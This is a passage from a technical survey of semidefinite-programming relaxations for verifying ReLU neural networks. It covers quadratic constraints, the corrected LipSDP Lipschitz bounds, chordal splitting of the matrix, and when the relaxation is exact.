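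Suppose the network has one hidden layer, the objective is Σ cᵢvᵢ, and the SDP has no constraints between neurons and no upper bounds on outputs (so no triangle cuts or hidden-layer bounds). Then a neuron with cᵢ > 0, whose output the objective pushes up, needs only the complementarity constraint. A neuron with cᵢ < 0 needs only v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z.

This holds because fixing the Gram vectors of the inputs determines every **z**ᵢ. Each **v**ᵢ is then subject only to its own three constraints, since nothing in the problem involves the inner product of two different outputs. The maximisation therefore separates into one small problem per neuron.

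For cᵢ > 0, the best choice is the top of the complementarity sphere, where the output is ½(zᵢ + ‖**z**ᵢ‖). As in the one-neuron problem, this point already satisfies both linear constraints. For cᵢ < 0, the linear constraints alone allow the output to fall to max(0, zᵢ). Complementarity also allows this value, because the sphere contains both the zero vector, whose output is 0, and **z**ᵢ, whose output is zᵢ.

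Substituting these choices eliminates the hidden neurons and gives a formula for the value of the SDP:

```
maximise    Σ(cᵢ>0) ½cᵢ( zᵢ + √Qᵢ )  −  Σ(cᵢ<0) |cᵢ| max(0, zᵢ)

where       zᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ
            Qᵢ = wᵢᵀXwᵢ + 2bᵢ(wᵢ·x) + bᵢ²

subject to  | 1  xᵀ |
            | x  X  |  ⪰ 0,     and the input constraints on x and X
```

Here wᵢ is the vector of weights of neuron i, X represents the products of inputs, and Qᵢ is ‖**z**ᵢ‖². The problem is still convex because each Qᵢ is linear in x and X, and both √Qᵢ and −max(0, zᵢ) are concave. The matrix has one row for each input and one extra row, but none for hidden neurons, which makes this the simplest case of splitting the large matrix into smaller ones.

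The exact verification problem has the same form, with |zᵢ| in place of √Qᵢ, so all of the error comes from neurons with positive weight. For the pair z₁ = x, z₂ = 2x and the objective 2v₁ − v₂, the formula is x + 1 − max(0, 2x), which has a maximum of 1 at x = 0. The second neuron's term is correct, so the whole error comes from the first neuron.

An upper bound on the outputs can cut off the top of a sphere, as the hidden-layer bound did on [−5, 1]. The formula's conditions then fail, and its terms for neurons with positive weight are overestimates. The terms for neurons with negative weight are still correct, because **v**ᵢ = max(0, zᵢ)**e** satisfies complementarity, the triangle cut and any correct hidden-layer bound.

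Dropping complementarity is a bigger problem with a second hidden layer, because the bound then depends on the length of **v** as well as its component along **e**. Let v = max(0, x) with x in [−1, 1], and let y = max(0, −v), which is always 0. Keeping only v ≥ 0 and v ≥ x in the first layer is not enough, even though a larger v lowers the second pre-activation. The relaxation allows y to reach ½(−v + ‖**v**‖), and without complementarity nothing limits ‖**v**‖, so the bound on y is infinite instead of ½.

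### Why product constraints make slope constraints unnecessary

The slope constraint has a simple expansion. Multiplying out and collecting terms gives

```
(vᵢ − vⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ − zᵢ + zⱼ)
    =  vᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) + vⱼ(vⱼ − zⱼ) − vᵢ(vⱼ − zⱼ) − vⱼ(vᵢ − zᵢ).
```

The first two terms on the right are the complementarity terms of the two neurons, which are zero. The other two subtract products of nonnegative quantities. Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Stability and Performance Analysis of Discrete-Time ReLU Recurrent Neural Networks*, write out the full list of such product constraints for every pair:

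```
vᵢvⱼ ≥ 0,     vᵢ(vⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0,     (vᵢ − zᵢ)(vⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0.
```

If the SDP contains complementarity and the constraints vᵢ(vⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0 in lifted form, it already implies every slope constraint. The proof for numbers carries over to the lifted matrix because it relies on an identity that follows from expanding products, and lifting is linear in those products. For Gram vectors, nonnegative factors don't guarantee a nonnegative product, but the proof doesn't need this step because the SDP requires the products to be nonnegative directly. The slope constraints can therefore be dropped for any depth, objective, input set or other constraints, even if complementarity is imposed only as an inequality.

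The reverse replacement, of product constraints with slope constraints, weakens the relaxation. Given complementarity, a slope constraint requires only that the sum of the lifted values of v₁(v₂ − z₂) and v₂(v₁ − z₁) be nonnegative. For **z**₁ = (0, 1) and **z**₂ = (0.6, 0.8), the tops of the two spheres are **v**₁ = (0.5, 0.5) and **v**₂ = (0.8, 0.4), and the two lifted values are −0.1 and 0.2. The slope constraint allows this because the sum is positive, but the first product constraint rules it out.

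At the tops of any two spheres, the two products add up to ½(‖**z**ᵢ‖‖**z**ⱼ‖ − **z**ᵢ·**z**ⱼ), which is nonnegative by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With one hidden layer, no upper bounds on outputs and no negative weights in the objective, the optimal solution of the basic SDP therefore already satisfies all the slope constraints, so adding them can't tighten the bound. They can only affect the bound if the network has more than one hidden layer, the outputs have upper bounds, or the objective has both positive and negative weights. In the example with 2v₁ − v₂, which has mixed signs, they lower the bound from 1 to 0.

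Multiplying a ReLU's pre-activation by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so each neuron can be rescaled separately in any valid quadratic constraint. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that this rescaling adds nothing new once complementarity and all the product constraints are present, because a nonnegative combination of products stays nonnegative after rescaling. Rescaling can help a method that uses only slope constraints.

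### Every quadratic constraint a ReLU satisfies

Could there be further quadratic constraints, beyond complementarity and products, that nobody has thought to add? Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*, characterise all of them. Their setting is a "repeated ReLU", n ReLUs side by side with pre-activations z and outputs v. The question is for which symmetric matrices M the quadratic form

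```
q(z, v) = (z, v)ᵀ M (z, v)
```

is nonnegative for every z in ℝⁿ when v = max(0, z).

The answer rests on a change of variables. Choose a sign for each neuron and put the signs on the diagonal of a matrix D, with +1 for active and −1 for inactive. Let r be the vector of absolute values |zᵢ|. Then z = Dr and v = ½(I + D)r, and the form becomes rᵀM_D r, where

```
        |    D     |ᵀ    |    D     |
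M_D  =  | ½(I + D) |  M  | ½(I + D) |.
```

For a fixed sign pattern, r runs over all nonnegative vectors. A symmetric matrix is called copositive if its quadratic form is nonnegative on all nonnegative vectors. So the ReLU satisfies the constraint given by M exactly when M_D is copositive for all 2ⁿ sign patterns. If some M_D is not copositive, its quadratic form is negative at some nonnegative r, and the substitution turns that r into pre-activations and outputs that violate the constraint.

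For one neuron, with q = az² + 2bzv + cv², the theorem requires a ≥ 0 (inactive) and a + 2b + c ≥ 0 (active). Any such form can be written as

```
q = a(v − z)² + (a + 2b + c)v² + 2(a + b)v(z − v),
```

which is a sum of squares plus a multiple of the complementarity term. An SDP satisfies squares automatically, so complementarity is the only useful constraint of this kind for a single neuron. With two neurons the products appear. If both are active, the condition concerns forms in v₁ and v₂, and v₁v₂ ≥ 0 is one of them. If only the first is active, it concerns forms in v₁ and v₂ − z₂.

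The earlier families are all special cases. For complementarity, M_D is the zero matrix under every sign pattern. A copositive form in the nonnegative quantities v and v − z stays copositive when a sign pattern sets some of them to zero. For slope constraints, and for the more general Zames–Falb multipliers that control theorists use for functions with bounded slope, M_D has only nonnegative entries. Vahedi Noori and colleagues prove that adding the Zames–Falb family to the first two does not enlarge the set of multipliers. Their proof uses the dual form of the slope identity to split a Zames–Falb multiplier into a diagonal part, which the free complementarity multipliers already cover, and an off-diagonal part, which the products already cover.

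This completeness has two limits. First, the forms have no constant term, so they can't express v ≥ 0 on its own, and they take the same values at (z, v) and (−z, −v). At any given z, two outputs therefore satisfy the whole set, the ReLU output max(0, z) and min(0, z), each taken coordinatewise. Including the constant 1 removes the ambiguity, and the same proof then applies with 1 as one more nonnegative variable. Second, the result covers only constraints that hold for all real z. On a bounded interval, other constraints also hold, such as the triangle cut and the hidden-layer bounds.

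### The tractable version

Deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so solvers approximate the condition by requiring the matrix to be the sum of a positive semidefinite matrix and one with no negative entries. Every such sum is copositive. Every copositive matrix up to size 4 can be written this way, but from size 5 on, some cannot.

Vahedi Noori and colleagues test the complete set on a feedback loop with four ReLUs, aiming to prove stability for the largest possible gain. They can prove stability up to a gain of about 0.70 with complementarity and a copositive form in v and v − z, and up to about 1.10 with the complete set. They take the difference as a sign that the smaller family is a strict subset of the complete set.

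The approximation of copositivity is a better explanation. Suppose q is strictly positive on all nonzero ReLU pairs. The term K Σ vᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ), with K > 0, is zero on ReLU pairs and positive wherever v and v − z are nonnegative but complementarity fails. By compactness, adding this term to q with a large enough K makes the sum positive for all nonnegative v and v − z that are not both zero. So q is a copositive form minus complementarity terms, which puts it in the smaller family. That family can therefore miss only forms that are zero at some nonzero ReLU pair, and because the stability test is a strict inequality, a slight perturbation of M avoids them. With exact copositivity, the two families would certify the same gains. But the complete set imposes 16 conditions on 4×4 matrices, where the approximation is exact, while the smaller family imposes one condition on an 8×8 matrix, where it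 isn't.

The same reasoning suggests that complementarity and copositivity alone are enough in principle, which is the dual counterpart of the exact completely positive formulation. In practice, one can impose either one large condition that the solver approximates badly or 2ⁿ small ones for n neurons. With four neurons, the complete set adds little time, taking 22.1 seconds to compute 20 points compared with 17.5 for the smaller family, but ten neurons need 1,024 conditions.

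### Nonnegative multipliers

For larger networks the practical choice is a single matrix of nonnegative weights. Copositive multipliers for ReLUs appear in Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, which uses them alongside Zames–Falb multipliers. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, include the constant term and use certificates of the form

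```
(1, v − z, v)ᵀ Q (1, v − z, v)  +  2 Σ Jᵢ vᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ),
```

where the Jᵢ may have either sign and Q is either copositive or, in the version they actually solve, has only nonnegative entries. Each entry of Q is the multiplier of one product constraint. The entries in the first row multiply v − z and v by 1, so they are the multipliers of the original linear constraints.

They prove that the version with nonnegative entries contains both the Zames–Falb multipliers and those of DeepSDP. DeepSDP's multipliers for v ≥ z and v ≥ 0 go into the first row of Q, its slope weights go into the block that pairs v − z with v, and the Jᵢ account for whatever remains on the diagonal of that block. An SDP with nonnegative multipliers therefore gives a bound at least as good as DeepSDP's, provided both treat the input set and any interval bounds the same way.

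Using only nonnegative entries gives the same bound as the standard approximation of copositivity, which also allows a positive semidefinite part. The certificate subtracts the constraint terms and requires the remainder to be positive semidefinite. If the subtracted terms include a positive semidefinite part, adding it back keeps the remainder positive semidefinite, so the same bound holds without it. In the lifted problem, the extra part would require certain squares to be nonnegative, which P ⪰ 0 already guarantees.

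Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation*, derive the lifted counterpart for feedback systems. The matrix of products among the entries of v − z and v must have no negative entries, and the entries for vᵢ(vᵢ − zᵢ) must be zero. In one of their examples, with two states and five ReLUs, the nonnegative multipliers prove stability where the Zames–Falb multipliers can't. The containment is therefore strict in a way that affects results, though one example can't show how often this happens.

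### LipSDP, where the coupling constraints were wrong

An invalid constraint has to go for the bound to mean anything, and a close relative of the slope constraint turned out to be invalid. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the DeepSDP approach to bound a network's Lipschitz constant, the smallest L for which ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all pairs of inputs. Their method, LipSDP, works with the differences Δz and Δv between two runs of the network. For a single neuron, the slope restriction gives

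```
Δv(Δz − Δv) ≥ 0,
```

which is valid. The most accurate version of LipSDP also coupled pairs of neurons, through

```
(Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)( (Δzᵢ − Δzⱼ) − (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ) ) ≥ 0.
```

This has the same form as the slope constraint between neurons in DeepSDP. There, (zᵢ, vᵢ) and (zⱼ, vⱼ) are two points on the graph of the same function, so the line between them has a slope in [0, 1]. But the differences (Δzᵢ, Δvᵢ) and (Δzⱼ, Δvⱼ) don't lie on a common graph, because each depends on where its neuron started.

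*Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (Pauli, Koch and colleagues, 2020) gives a counterexample with two ReLUs. The pre-activations are (0, 1) in one run and (−1.5, 0) in the other, so Δz = (1.5, 1) and Δv = (0, 1). The left-hand side of the coupling constraint is then (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5.

They also give a network for which the bound fails badly. It has one input and two tanh neurons, both with input weight −1 but with biases −1 and 1. Its output is the second neuron minus the first, plus a constant, and it closely follows a cosine on [−π/2, π/2], so its Lipschitz constant is about 1. LipSDP with coupling certifies every positive L as a Lipschitz bound for this network. Because the weights are equal, Δz₁ = Δz₂ for any two inputs, and the coupling constraint reduces to −(Δv₁ − Δv₂)² ≥ 0. This forces the two neurons' outputs to change by the same amount, which would make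 the network constant. The constraint would be valid if the biases were equal, but here the neurons are on different parts of the tanh curve.

Pauli and colleagues state the corrected theorem, which drops all the coupling multipliers and keeps one nonnegative multiplier per neuron. The faster versions of LipSDP never used coupling, so they are unaffected. The original paper reported that its tightest version gave bounds almost equal to a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. That closeness is no longer evidence of accuracy, because an invalid constraint can push a supposed upper bound below the true value. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) still cites the original lemma for the set of multipliers.

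Are there any valid couplings for differences? In their paper on the complete set, Vahedi Noori and colleagues answer this with the same change of variables, applied to two runs at once. It gives 4ⁿ copositivity conditions, one for each pair of sign patterns. They had first conjectured that the single-neuron constraints were the whole set, and then found a counterexample, a network with hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron. The single-neuron constraints bound its Lipschitz constant by 1.2528, and the complete set gives 1.1817, which matches to four decimals the largest ratio among ten million sampled pairs of inputs. One new coupling that they extract from the theory is

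```
(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² + 2Δv₁Δv₂ ≥ 0.
```

This constraint is valid for every pair of ReLUs, but adding it left the bound for this network at 1.2528. The improvement must therefore come from other constraints in the complete set.

### Constraints fitted to a bounded interval

These characterisations all describe the ReLU on the whole real line, but verification usually supplies an interval for each pre-activation. Khalife and colleagues search for quadratic constraints that hold on a given interval. They fit candidate quadratics to sample points on and off the graph of the activation function, then try to prove each candidate with a sum-of-squares certificate, an algebraic proof that a polynomial is nonnegative on a set. Only proven candidates enter the SDP, so the sampling affects how tight the result is, but not whether it is valid. For tanh networks, general-purpose constraints gave output intervals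 39% to 95% wider than those from the fitted constraints.

For the ReLU they skip the fitting, since its three constraints are already exact, and instead impose complementarity and copositive constraints on blocks of at most ten neurons. On ACAS Xu, a benchmark set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, this reduced the average width of the first output's interval from 182.2 to 128.2 but increased the average solver time per bound from 8.3 to 239 seconds.

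Two of the removal proofs bear on this result. The semidefinite part of the copositive approximation is superfluous, for the reason given above, so a matrix of nonnegative entries would give the same bounds with a smaller SDP. The simpler method in the comparison writes complementarity as an inequality and also imposes interval bounds on the hidden outputs, a combination that can lose accuracy in every layer but the last. The blocks allow multipliers of either sign again, so some of the improvement may come from treating complementarity as an equality rather than from the coupling between neurons. Running the simpler method with multipliers of either sign would separate the two effects with almost no extra computation.

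## Proofs that the large matrix can be split

Dropping constraints leaves the matrix P at its full size. Another way to make the SDP easier to solve is to keep all the constraints and replace the single condition P ⪰ 0 with conditions on smaller matrices. For a layered network, this can be done without changing the bound.

### Entries that appear in no constraint

The complementarity constraint for a neuron in layer k contains the square of its output and the products of that output with the outputs of layer k − 1. The input constraints and hidden-layer bounds contain only squares and first-row entries. Products of outputs from layers two or more apart therefore appear in no constraint of the basic SDP except the requirement that P be positive semidefinite, so it is enough that some choice of these entries satisfies that requirement.

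A theorem from 1984 settles when such a choice exists. Zheng, Fantuzzi and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Chordal and factor-width decompositions for scalable semidefinite and polynomial optimization*, review it along with its dual. Draw a graph with a vertex for each row of the matrix and an edge for each pair of rows whose entry is specified. A clique is a set of vertices that are all joined to each other, and it is maximal if no larger clique contains it. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more vertices has a chord, an edge that joins two non-neighbouring vertices of the cycle. **If the graph is chordal, the missing entries can be filled in to make the matrix positive semidefinite exactly when the submatrix of every maximal clique is positive semidefinite.**

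A cycle of four vertices shows why the chords matter. Let the diagonal entries and the entries for pairs 12, 23 and 34 be 1, and let the entry for pair 41 be −1. Each fully specified 2×2 submatrix is positive semidefinite. But the first three pairs force the four unit Gram vectors to be equal, and the last pair requires the fourth to be the opposite of the first, so no positive semidefinite completion exists.

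### Three small layers

Take a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of two neurons each. Its matrix has nine rows, which fall into these groups:

```
          1    x    v¹   v²   v³
    1     •    •    •    •    •
    x     •    •    •    ?    ?
    v¹    •    •    •    •    ?
    v²    •    ?    •    •    •
    v³    •    ?    ?    •    •
```

The question marks are the free entries. The basic SDP also doesn't use the product of two different neurons in the same layer, but the pattern has to include it, because otherwise two neurons in one layer and two in the next would form a cycle of four without a chord. With these entries included, the graph is chordal and its maximal cliques are (1, x, v¹), (1, v¹, v²) and (1, v², v³). One condition on a 9×9 matrix becomes three conditions on 5×5 matrices, and neighbouring blocks overlap in a 3×3 matrix.

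Gram vectors give a short proof for a chain of blocks like this one. The first block gives vectors for 1, x and v¹, and the second gives vectors for 1, v¹ and v². The shared vectors have the same inner products in both blocks, so a rotation or reflection of the second set makes its shared vectors coincide with those in the first. All the vectors then lie in one space, and the inner products of **x** with **v**² are the missing entries. The third block attaches in the same way. If every block has rank 1, all the vectors lie on the line through **e**, so the completed matrix also has rank 1. A worst-case input can then be read from the blocks, just as it could from the full matrix.

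The saving in unknowns depends on depth. The 9×9 matrix has 45 distinct entries, of which 12 are free. The three blocks also have 45 entries between them, but the overlaps duplicate 12, so 33 are independent. With 784 inputs, as for small digit images, and nine hidden layers of 100 neurons, the difference is much larger:

| | One matrix | Layer blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 1,685 | 885 once, 201 eight times |
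| Entries | 1,420,455 | 554,463 |
| Duplicates that must agree | 0 | 41,208 |
| Independent entries | 1,420,455 | 513,255 |

The duplicates need equality constraints, which add to the computation. Zheng and colleagues give the time per interior-point iteration as on the order of n³m + n²m² + m³, for a matrix with n rows and m equality constraints. The smallest blocks therefore don't always need the least computation. For a box of inputs, the theorem would also allow splitting the 885-row block into 784 blocks of 102 rows, one for each input, but these would need about four million equality constraints. With a single hidden layer, splitting the matrix into one block per neuron, (1, x, vᵢ), is also lossless. Maximising over each vᵢ separately then gives the formula without hidden neurons from the previous section.

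### The equivalence proof for LayerSDP

Batten and colleagues apply this argument to the basic SDP with triangle cuts added. Their method, LayerSDP, has one matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers and requires adjacent matrices to agree on their shared entries. They prove that its optimum equals that of the single-matrix SDP with the same cuts. Any feasible large matrix can be split into feasible blocks and, by the completion theorem, feasible blocks can be assembled into a feasible large matrix. The objective and the triangle cuts use only the first row, so the objective value stays the same and the cuts fit inside the blocks. The proof also works without the cuts, so any gain in tightness over the basic SDP comes from them, not from the split.

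Merging several layers into one block also loses no accuracy, and it gives fewer equality constraints but larger matrices. A faster variant does lose accuracy, because it requires neighbouring blocks to agree only on the first row, which contains the outputs but not their products. The number of equality constraints then grows linearly with layer width instead of quadratically. Batten and colleagues prove only that this variant is at least as tight as the triangle LP.

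Splitting the SDP may give a bound no tighter than the LP's if the second block receives only the values of the neurons it shares with the first. Let x lie in [0, 1], let v₁ and v₂ both equal max(0, x), and let y = max(0, v₁ − v₂), which is always 0. Interval propagation puts the last pre-activation in [−1, 1]. With triangle cuts and hidden-layer bounds, the fully consistent SDP gives y ≤ ¼. Complementarity puts the parts of **v**₁ and **v**₂ perpendicular to **e** on a sphere whose diameter is the perpendicular part of **x**. That part has length at most ½, so the perpendicular parts of **v**₁ and **v**₂ are at most ½ apart. If the second block receives only the numbers v₁ = v₂ = ½, the two vectors can have opposite perpendicular parts of length ½ each, and the bound rises to ½, the same as the LP's.

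### Splitting the certificate in DeepSDP

DeepSDP's matrix M has actual zeros where P has free entries. The dual theorem says that a matrix with a chordal pattern of nonzeros is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of positive semidefinite matrices, each supported on one maximal clique. Zheng and colleagues give a three-row example:

```
| 2  1  0 |     | 2   1   0 |     | 0   0   0 |
| 1  1  1 |  =  | 1  0.5  0 |  +  | 0  0.5  1 |
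| 0  1  2 |     | 0   0   0 |     | 0   1   2 |
```

For a network, this means the quadratic certificate splits into nonnegative pieces, each involving only two neighbouring layers. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2021), in *Exploiting Sparsity for Neural Network Verification*, used this pattern to solve DeepSDP faster without losing accuracy. Xue, Lindemann and Alur (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for SDP-based Neural Network Verification*, regard the pattern for DeepSDP as only conjectured in the earlier work, and prove it. They also allow properties that relate the output to the input.

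Such a property can turn the chain into a ring without chords. For example, a limit on ‖f(x) − x‖ introduces products of inputs and neurons in the last hidden layer. Xue and colleagues fix this by joining the last hidden layer to every other layer. Each block then contains two neighbouring layers, along with the last hidden layer and the constant. They prove that the split problem is feasible for exactly the same multipliers as DeepSDP, but every block grows by the width of the last hidden layer. The verification problem doesn't need this fix, because its objective involves only the last hidden layer.

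Xue and colleagues then split most of these blocks again by setting the products with the last hidden layer to zero. They prove that the resulting bound is valid and conjecture that it is also lossless, because they saw no loss in experiments. Those experiments only compute linear bounds on the output and limits on ‖f(x)‖ relative to ‖x‖. Neither involves a product of an input and a last-layer neuron, so the plain chain is already lossless for both, provided that one block contains both of the last two hidden layers. The conjecture remains untested for properties that do involve such products, which close the chain into a ring. Zheng and colleagues note that every nonchordal pattern admits some positive semidefinite matrices that don't split, so a proof would have to use something specific to DeepSDP.

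### Constraints that break the chain

Any constraint that uses only products within one layer or between neighbouring layers can be added to the SDP without changing the blocks. Xue and colleagues prove this for every quadratic constraint on the pre-activations and outputs of a single layer. Their result covers hidden-layer bounds, as well as slope and product constraints between two neurons in the same layer.

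Their equivalence theorem leaves out slope constraints because they take the LipSDP counterexample to show that only a diagonal multiplier matrix is valid. But that counterexample doesn't apply to DeepSDP, and slope constraints within a layer fit inside the blocks of the split matrix.

Slope constraints between neurons in different layers don't fit in the blocks, even when the layers are neighbours. Let neuron i be in layer k and neuron j in layer k + 1. The slope constraint contains vⱼzᵢ, and zᵢ is a weighted sum of outputs from layer k − 1, so the constraint multiplies variables two layers apart. Including these constraints for all neighbouring layers would require blocks of three layers. Including them for all pairs of neurons, as the full DeepSDP does, fills the whole matrix. *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification* (Newton and Papachristodoulou, 2022) omits all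 slope constraints for this reason, and because their number grows with the square of the number of neurons. A network with nine layers of 100 neurons has 404,550 pairs of neurons, of which 44,550 lie within a layer.

Splitting the matrix preserves some product constraints between neighbouring layers. With i and j as before, vᵢvⱼ ≥ 0 and vᵢ(vⱼ − zⱼ) ≥ 0 both fit in a block, but vⱼ(vᵢ − zᵢ) ≥ 0 does not. Deriving the slope constraint from product constraints requires both mixed products, so that derivation does not work here.

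The completion theorem guarantees a positive semidefinite completion but not a nonnegative one, so it can't replace the nonnegativity constraints lost in the split. Setting complementarity aside, suppose that three neurons in consecutive layers have Gram vectors (0.3, −0.3), (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9), with **e** = (1, 0). The products of neighbours are 0 and 0.36, so both blocks have only nonnegative entries. But the blocks force the remaining entry, the product of the first and third outputs, to be −0.18. Requiring that entry to be nonnegative would rule this case out, but no constraint within the blocks does.

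One way to avoid the conflict is to design constraints for the blocks from the start. Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio do this in *Iteratively Enhanced Semidefinite Relaxations for Efficient Neural Network Verification* by adding one nonlinear constraint to each layer block. They point out that an earlier family of nonconvex cuts, by Ma and Sojoudi, requires the full matrix, which takes a lot of computation.

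### Always-active neurons

Deleting inactive neurons makes the blocks smaller and leaves the chain intact. Substituting z for v in an always-active neuron also removes a row, but its effect on the bound depends on whether the matrix has been split.

In the full matrix, this substitution can only tighten the bound, as long as the neuron's interval constraint is kept as a constraint on z. Substitution makes the vectors **v** and **z** equal. The ordinary constraints with a triangle cut make only their components along **e** equal, so **v** can still differ from **z** in other directions. In the example with two identical neurons on [0, 1], substitution gives y = max(0, x − x) and lowers the bound from ¼ to the correct value of 0.

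The constraints of Lan and colleagues recover part of this effect without eliminating anything. In every block but the last, they require the sum of **z** − **v** over the layer's always-active neurons to be the zero vector. This constraint has a nonlinear form, but in these blocks it is linear in the matrix because the corresponding first-row sum is already zero. Substitution is stronger because it requires **z** − **v** to be zero for each of these neurons separately.

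The difficulty comes from combining substitution with layer blocks. Suppose a neuron in layer k + 1 receives input from an always-active neuron in layer k. After substitution, the complementarity constraint for the neuron in layer k + 1 contains products of its output with outputs from layer k − 1. If some neurons in layer k − 1 are always active too, the substitution continues backwards and can reach the inputs. The blocks have no entries for these products. Batten and colleagues avoid the problem by deleting only inactive neurons.

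Boyer and colleagues eliminate the active ones as well, except in the last hidden layer, and replace each missing product with linear bounds. For an earlier variable s in [l, u] and an output y in [0, h], the valid bounds are

```
max( l·y,  u·y + h·s − h·u )  ≤  s·y  ≤  min( u·y,  l·y + h·s − h·l ).
```

These are McCormick bounds, which come from multiplying pairs of interval constraints, such as (s − l)y ≥ 0. (Boyer and colleagues print the upper and lower pairs the wrong way round. With s = y = ½ and both intervals equal to [0, 1], their version would require ¼ ≥ ½.) The complementarity equality then becomes a set of inequalities, with linear expressions replacing the distant products.

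Accuracy can suffer in two ways. A linear bound may be off by as much as h(u − l)/4 for each product, and the errors add up over all the distant variables that feed a neuron. Each product also has two possible upper bounds and two possible lower bounds, so the number of valid combinations doubles with every product, but Boyer and colleagues keep only four constraints per neuron.

The pair of neurons that separated the SDP from the LP in the first section shows both losses. Let x₁ and x₂ lie in [−1, 1], and put a layer of always-active neurons a₁ = x₁ + 1 and a₂ = x₂ + 1 in between. The last layer computes y₁ = max(0, a₁ + a₂ − 2) and y₂ = max(0, a₁ − a₂), and the objective is y₁ + y₂. With triangle cuts and hidden-layer bounds throughout, the results are:

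| Treatment of a₁ and a₂ | Bound on y₁ + y₂ |
|---|---|
| True maximum | 2 |
| Kept in the blocks, or substituted in the full matrix | 2.41 |
| Substituted, with every combination of McCormick bounds | 2.83 |
| Substituted, with four constraints per neuron | 3 |
| Triangle LP | 3 |

With four constraints per neuron, the SDP no longer has any advantage over the LP in this example. Adding one variable for each distant product, with its four linear bounds, has the same effect as imposing every combination, without requiring exponentially many constraints. These variables would not enlarge any semidefinite block, although a deep network could need very many of them.

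In exchange, the blocks are smaller, because a block for layers k and k + 1 has rows only for the constant and the neurons that can switch, plus the inputs in the first block. Boyer and colleagues tested SDP methods with and without active-neuron elimination on a digit classifier with layers of 100 neurons. Elimination cut the computation time of one earlier SDP method by more than half, regardless of the proportion of stable neurons. It cut LayerSDP's time by more than 40% when active neurons outnumbered undecided ones by over two to one. It also lowered the share of images certified, most of all for their own multi-class SDP, which they tested on only ten images. The bound loosened less where a larger share of the neurons was always active. Boyer and colleagues expect tighter intervals for the active neurons to reduce this loss further, which is consistent with the h(u − l)/4 estimate.

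## Theorems on when the relaxation is exact

Removing constraints and splitting the matrix preserve the SDP bound, including any gap between it and the true answer. Zhang (2020) and Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025, 2026) looked for networks where there is no gap. Their theorems all concern a single hidden layer and cover fewer networks than the abstracts suggest. The 2025 theorem on ball-shaped input sets and the main theorem of the 2026 paper are false as stated, as small counterexamples show.

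### Projecting a point onto a hyperbola

Zhang studies the attack problem of finding the smallest change to a clean input that makes the classifier prefer a given wrong label. Verification over a ball of inputs swaps this problem's objective and constraint, and the SDP relaxations of the two problems are related in the same way. If the smallest distance in the relaxed attack problem exceeds ε, then no feasible matrix combines a distance of at most ε with that label, so the SDP for the ball of radius ε certifies the input. Conversely, if that SDP certifies the input, then the smallest distance exceeds ε.

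A wrong label means that the outputs of the last hidden layer lie in a half-space. Zhang replaces the half-space with a ball of radius ρ around a chosen target output v̂ and calls this the least-squares restriction of the attack problem. If ρ grows and the target moves away with it, the ball approaches the half-space, so the original problem is a limiting case. For one neuron with weight 1 and no bias, the restricted problem is

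```
minimise  |z − z̄|    subject to    |max(0, z) − v̂| ≤ ρ,
```

where z̄ is the clean value.

In the SDP the distance becomes ‖**z** − z̄**e**‖. The vector **v** must lie in the spherical cap that **z** determines, and within ρ of v̂**e**. Zhang solves for **v** first. If v̂**e** is above the cap, the nearest point of the cap lies on the line from v̂**e** to the sphere's centre ½**z**, at a distance of ‖v̂**e** − ½**z**‖ − ½‖**z**‖. This distance may be at most ρ, and doubling both sides gives

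```
‖z − 2v̂e‖ − ‖z‖ ≤ 2ρ      (z and e are vectors here).
```

The left-hand side is the difference between the distances from **z** to two fixed points, 2v̂**e** and the origin. The points where this difference has a given value form one branch of a hyperbola, or one sheet of a hyperboloid in higher dimensions. When 0 < ρ < v̂, the vectors that violate the inequality fill a convex region that contains the origin, opens downwards and has its tip at (v̂ − ρ)**e**. If z̄ < v̂ − ρ, the clean point z̄**e** is inside this region, and the SDP minimizes the distance from that point to the region's boundary.

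The tip is the correct answer, because v̂ − ρ is the smallest real z that reaches the target. The SDP is therefore exact when no other boundary point is closer to z̄**e**. From a point just below the tip, the tip is closest. From a point far below it, the sides of the region are closer, and the optimal **z** leans away from **e**. The change happens when the distance to the tip equals the boundary's radius of curvature there, which is (v̂² − ρ²)/ρ. So the SDP is exact when

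```
v̂ − z̄ ≤ v̂²/ρ.
```

Zhang derives this criterion, with a strict inequality, from the S-lemma, a duality theorem for problems with one quadratic objective and one quadratic constraint. When ρ ≥ v̂, an output of 0 already meets the target, the hyperbola degenerates, and the SDP is exact for every z̄.

For a positive target, the SDP can therefore fail only if z̄ is negative and ρ is in a middle range. With v̂ = 1 and z̄ = −2, that range is ⅓ to 1. At ρ = ½, a real z has to move from −2 to ½, a distance of 2.5. The SDP also allows the vector **z** ≈ (0.25, 0.968). Its length is 1 and its distance from 2**e** is 2, so the two differ by exactly 2ρ. Its distance from the clean point is √6 ≈ 2.45, which is less than 2.5.

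The relaxation fails near the top of the range because the SDP bound changes continuously with ρ, while the true distance does not. When ρ reaches 1, the true distance drops from 2 to 0, since the clean input's output of 0 then counts as a hit. The bound must therefore fall below the true distance before ρ reaches 1.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

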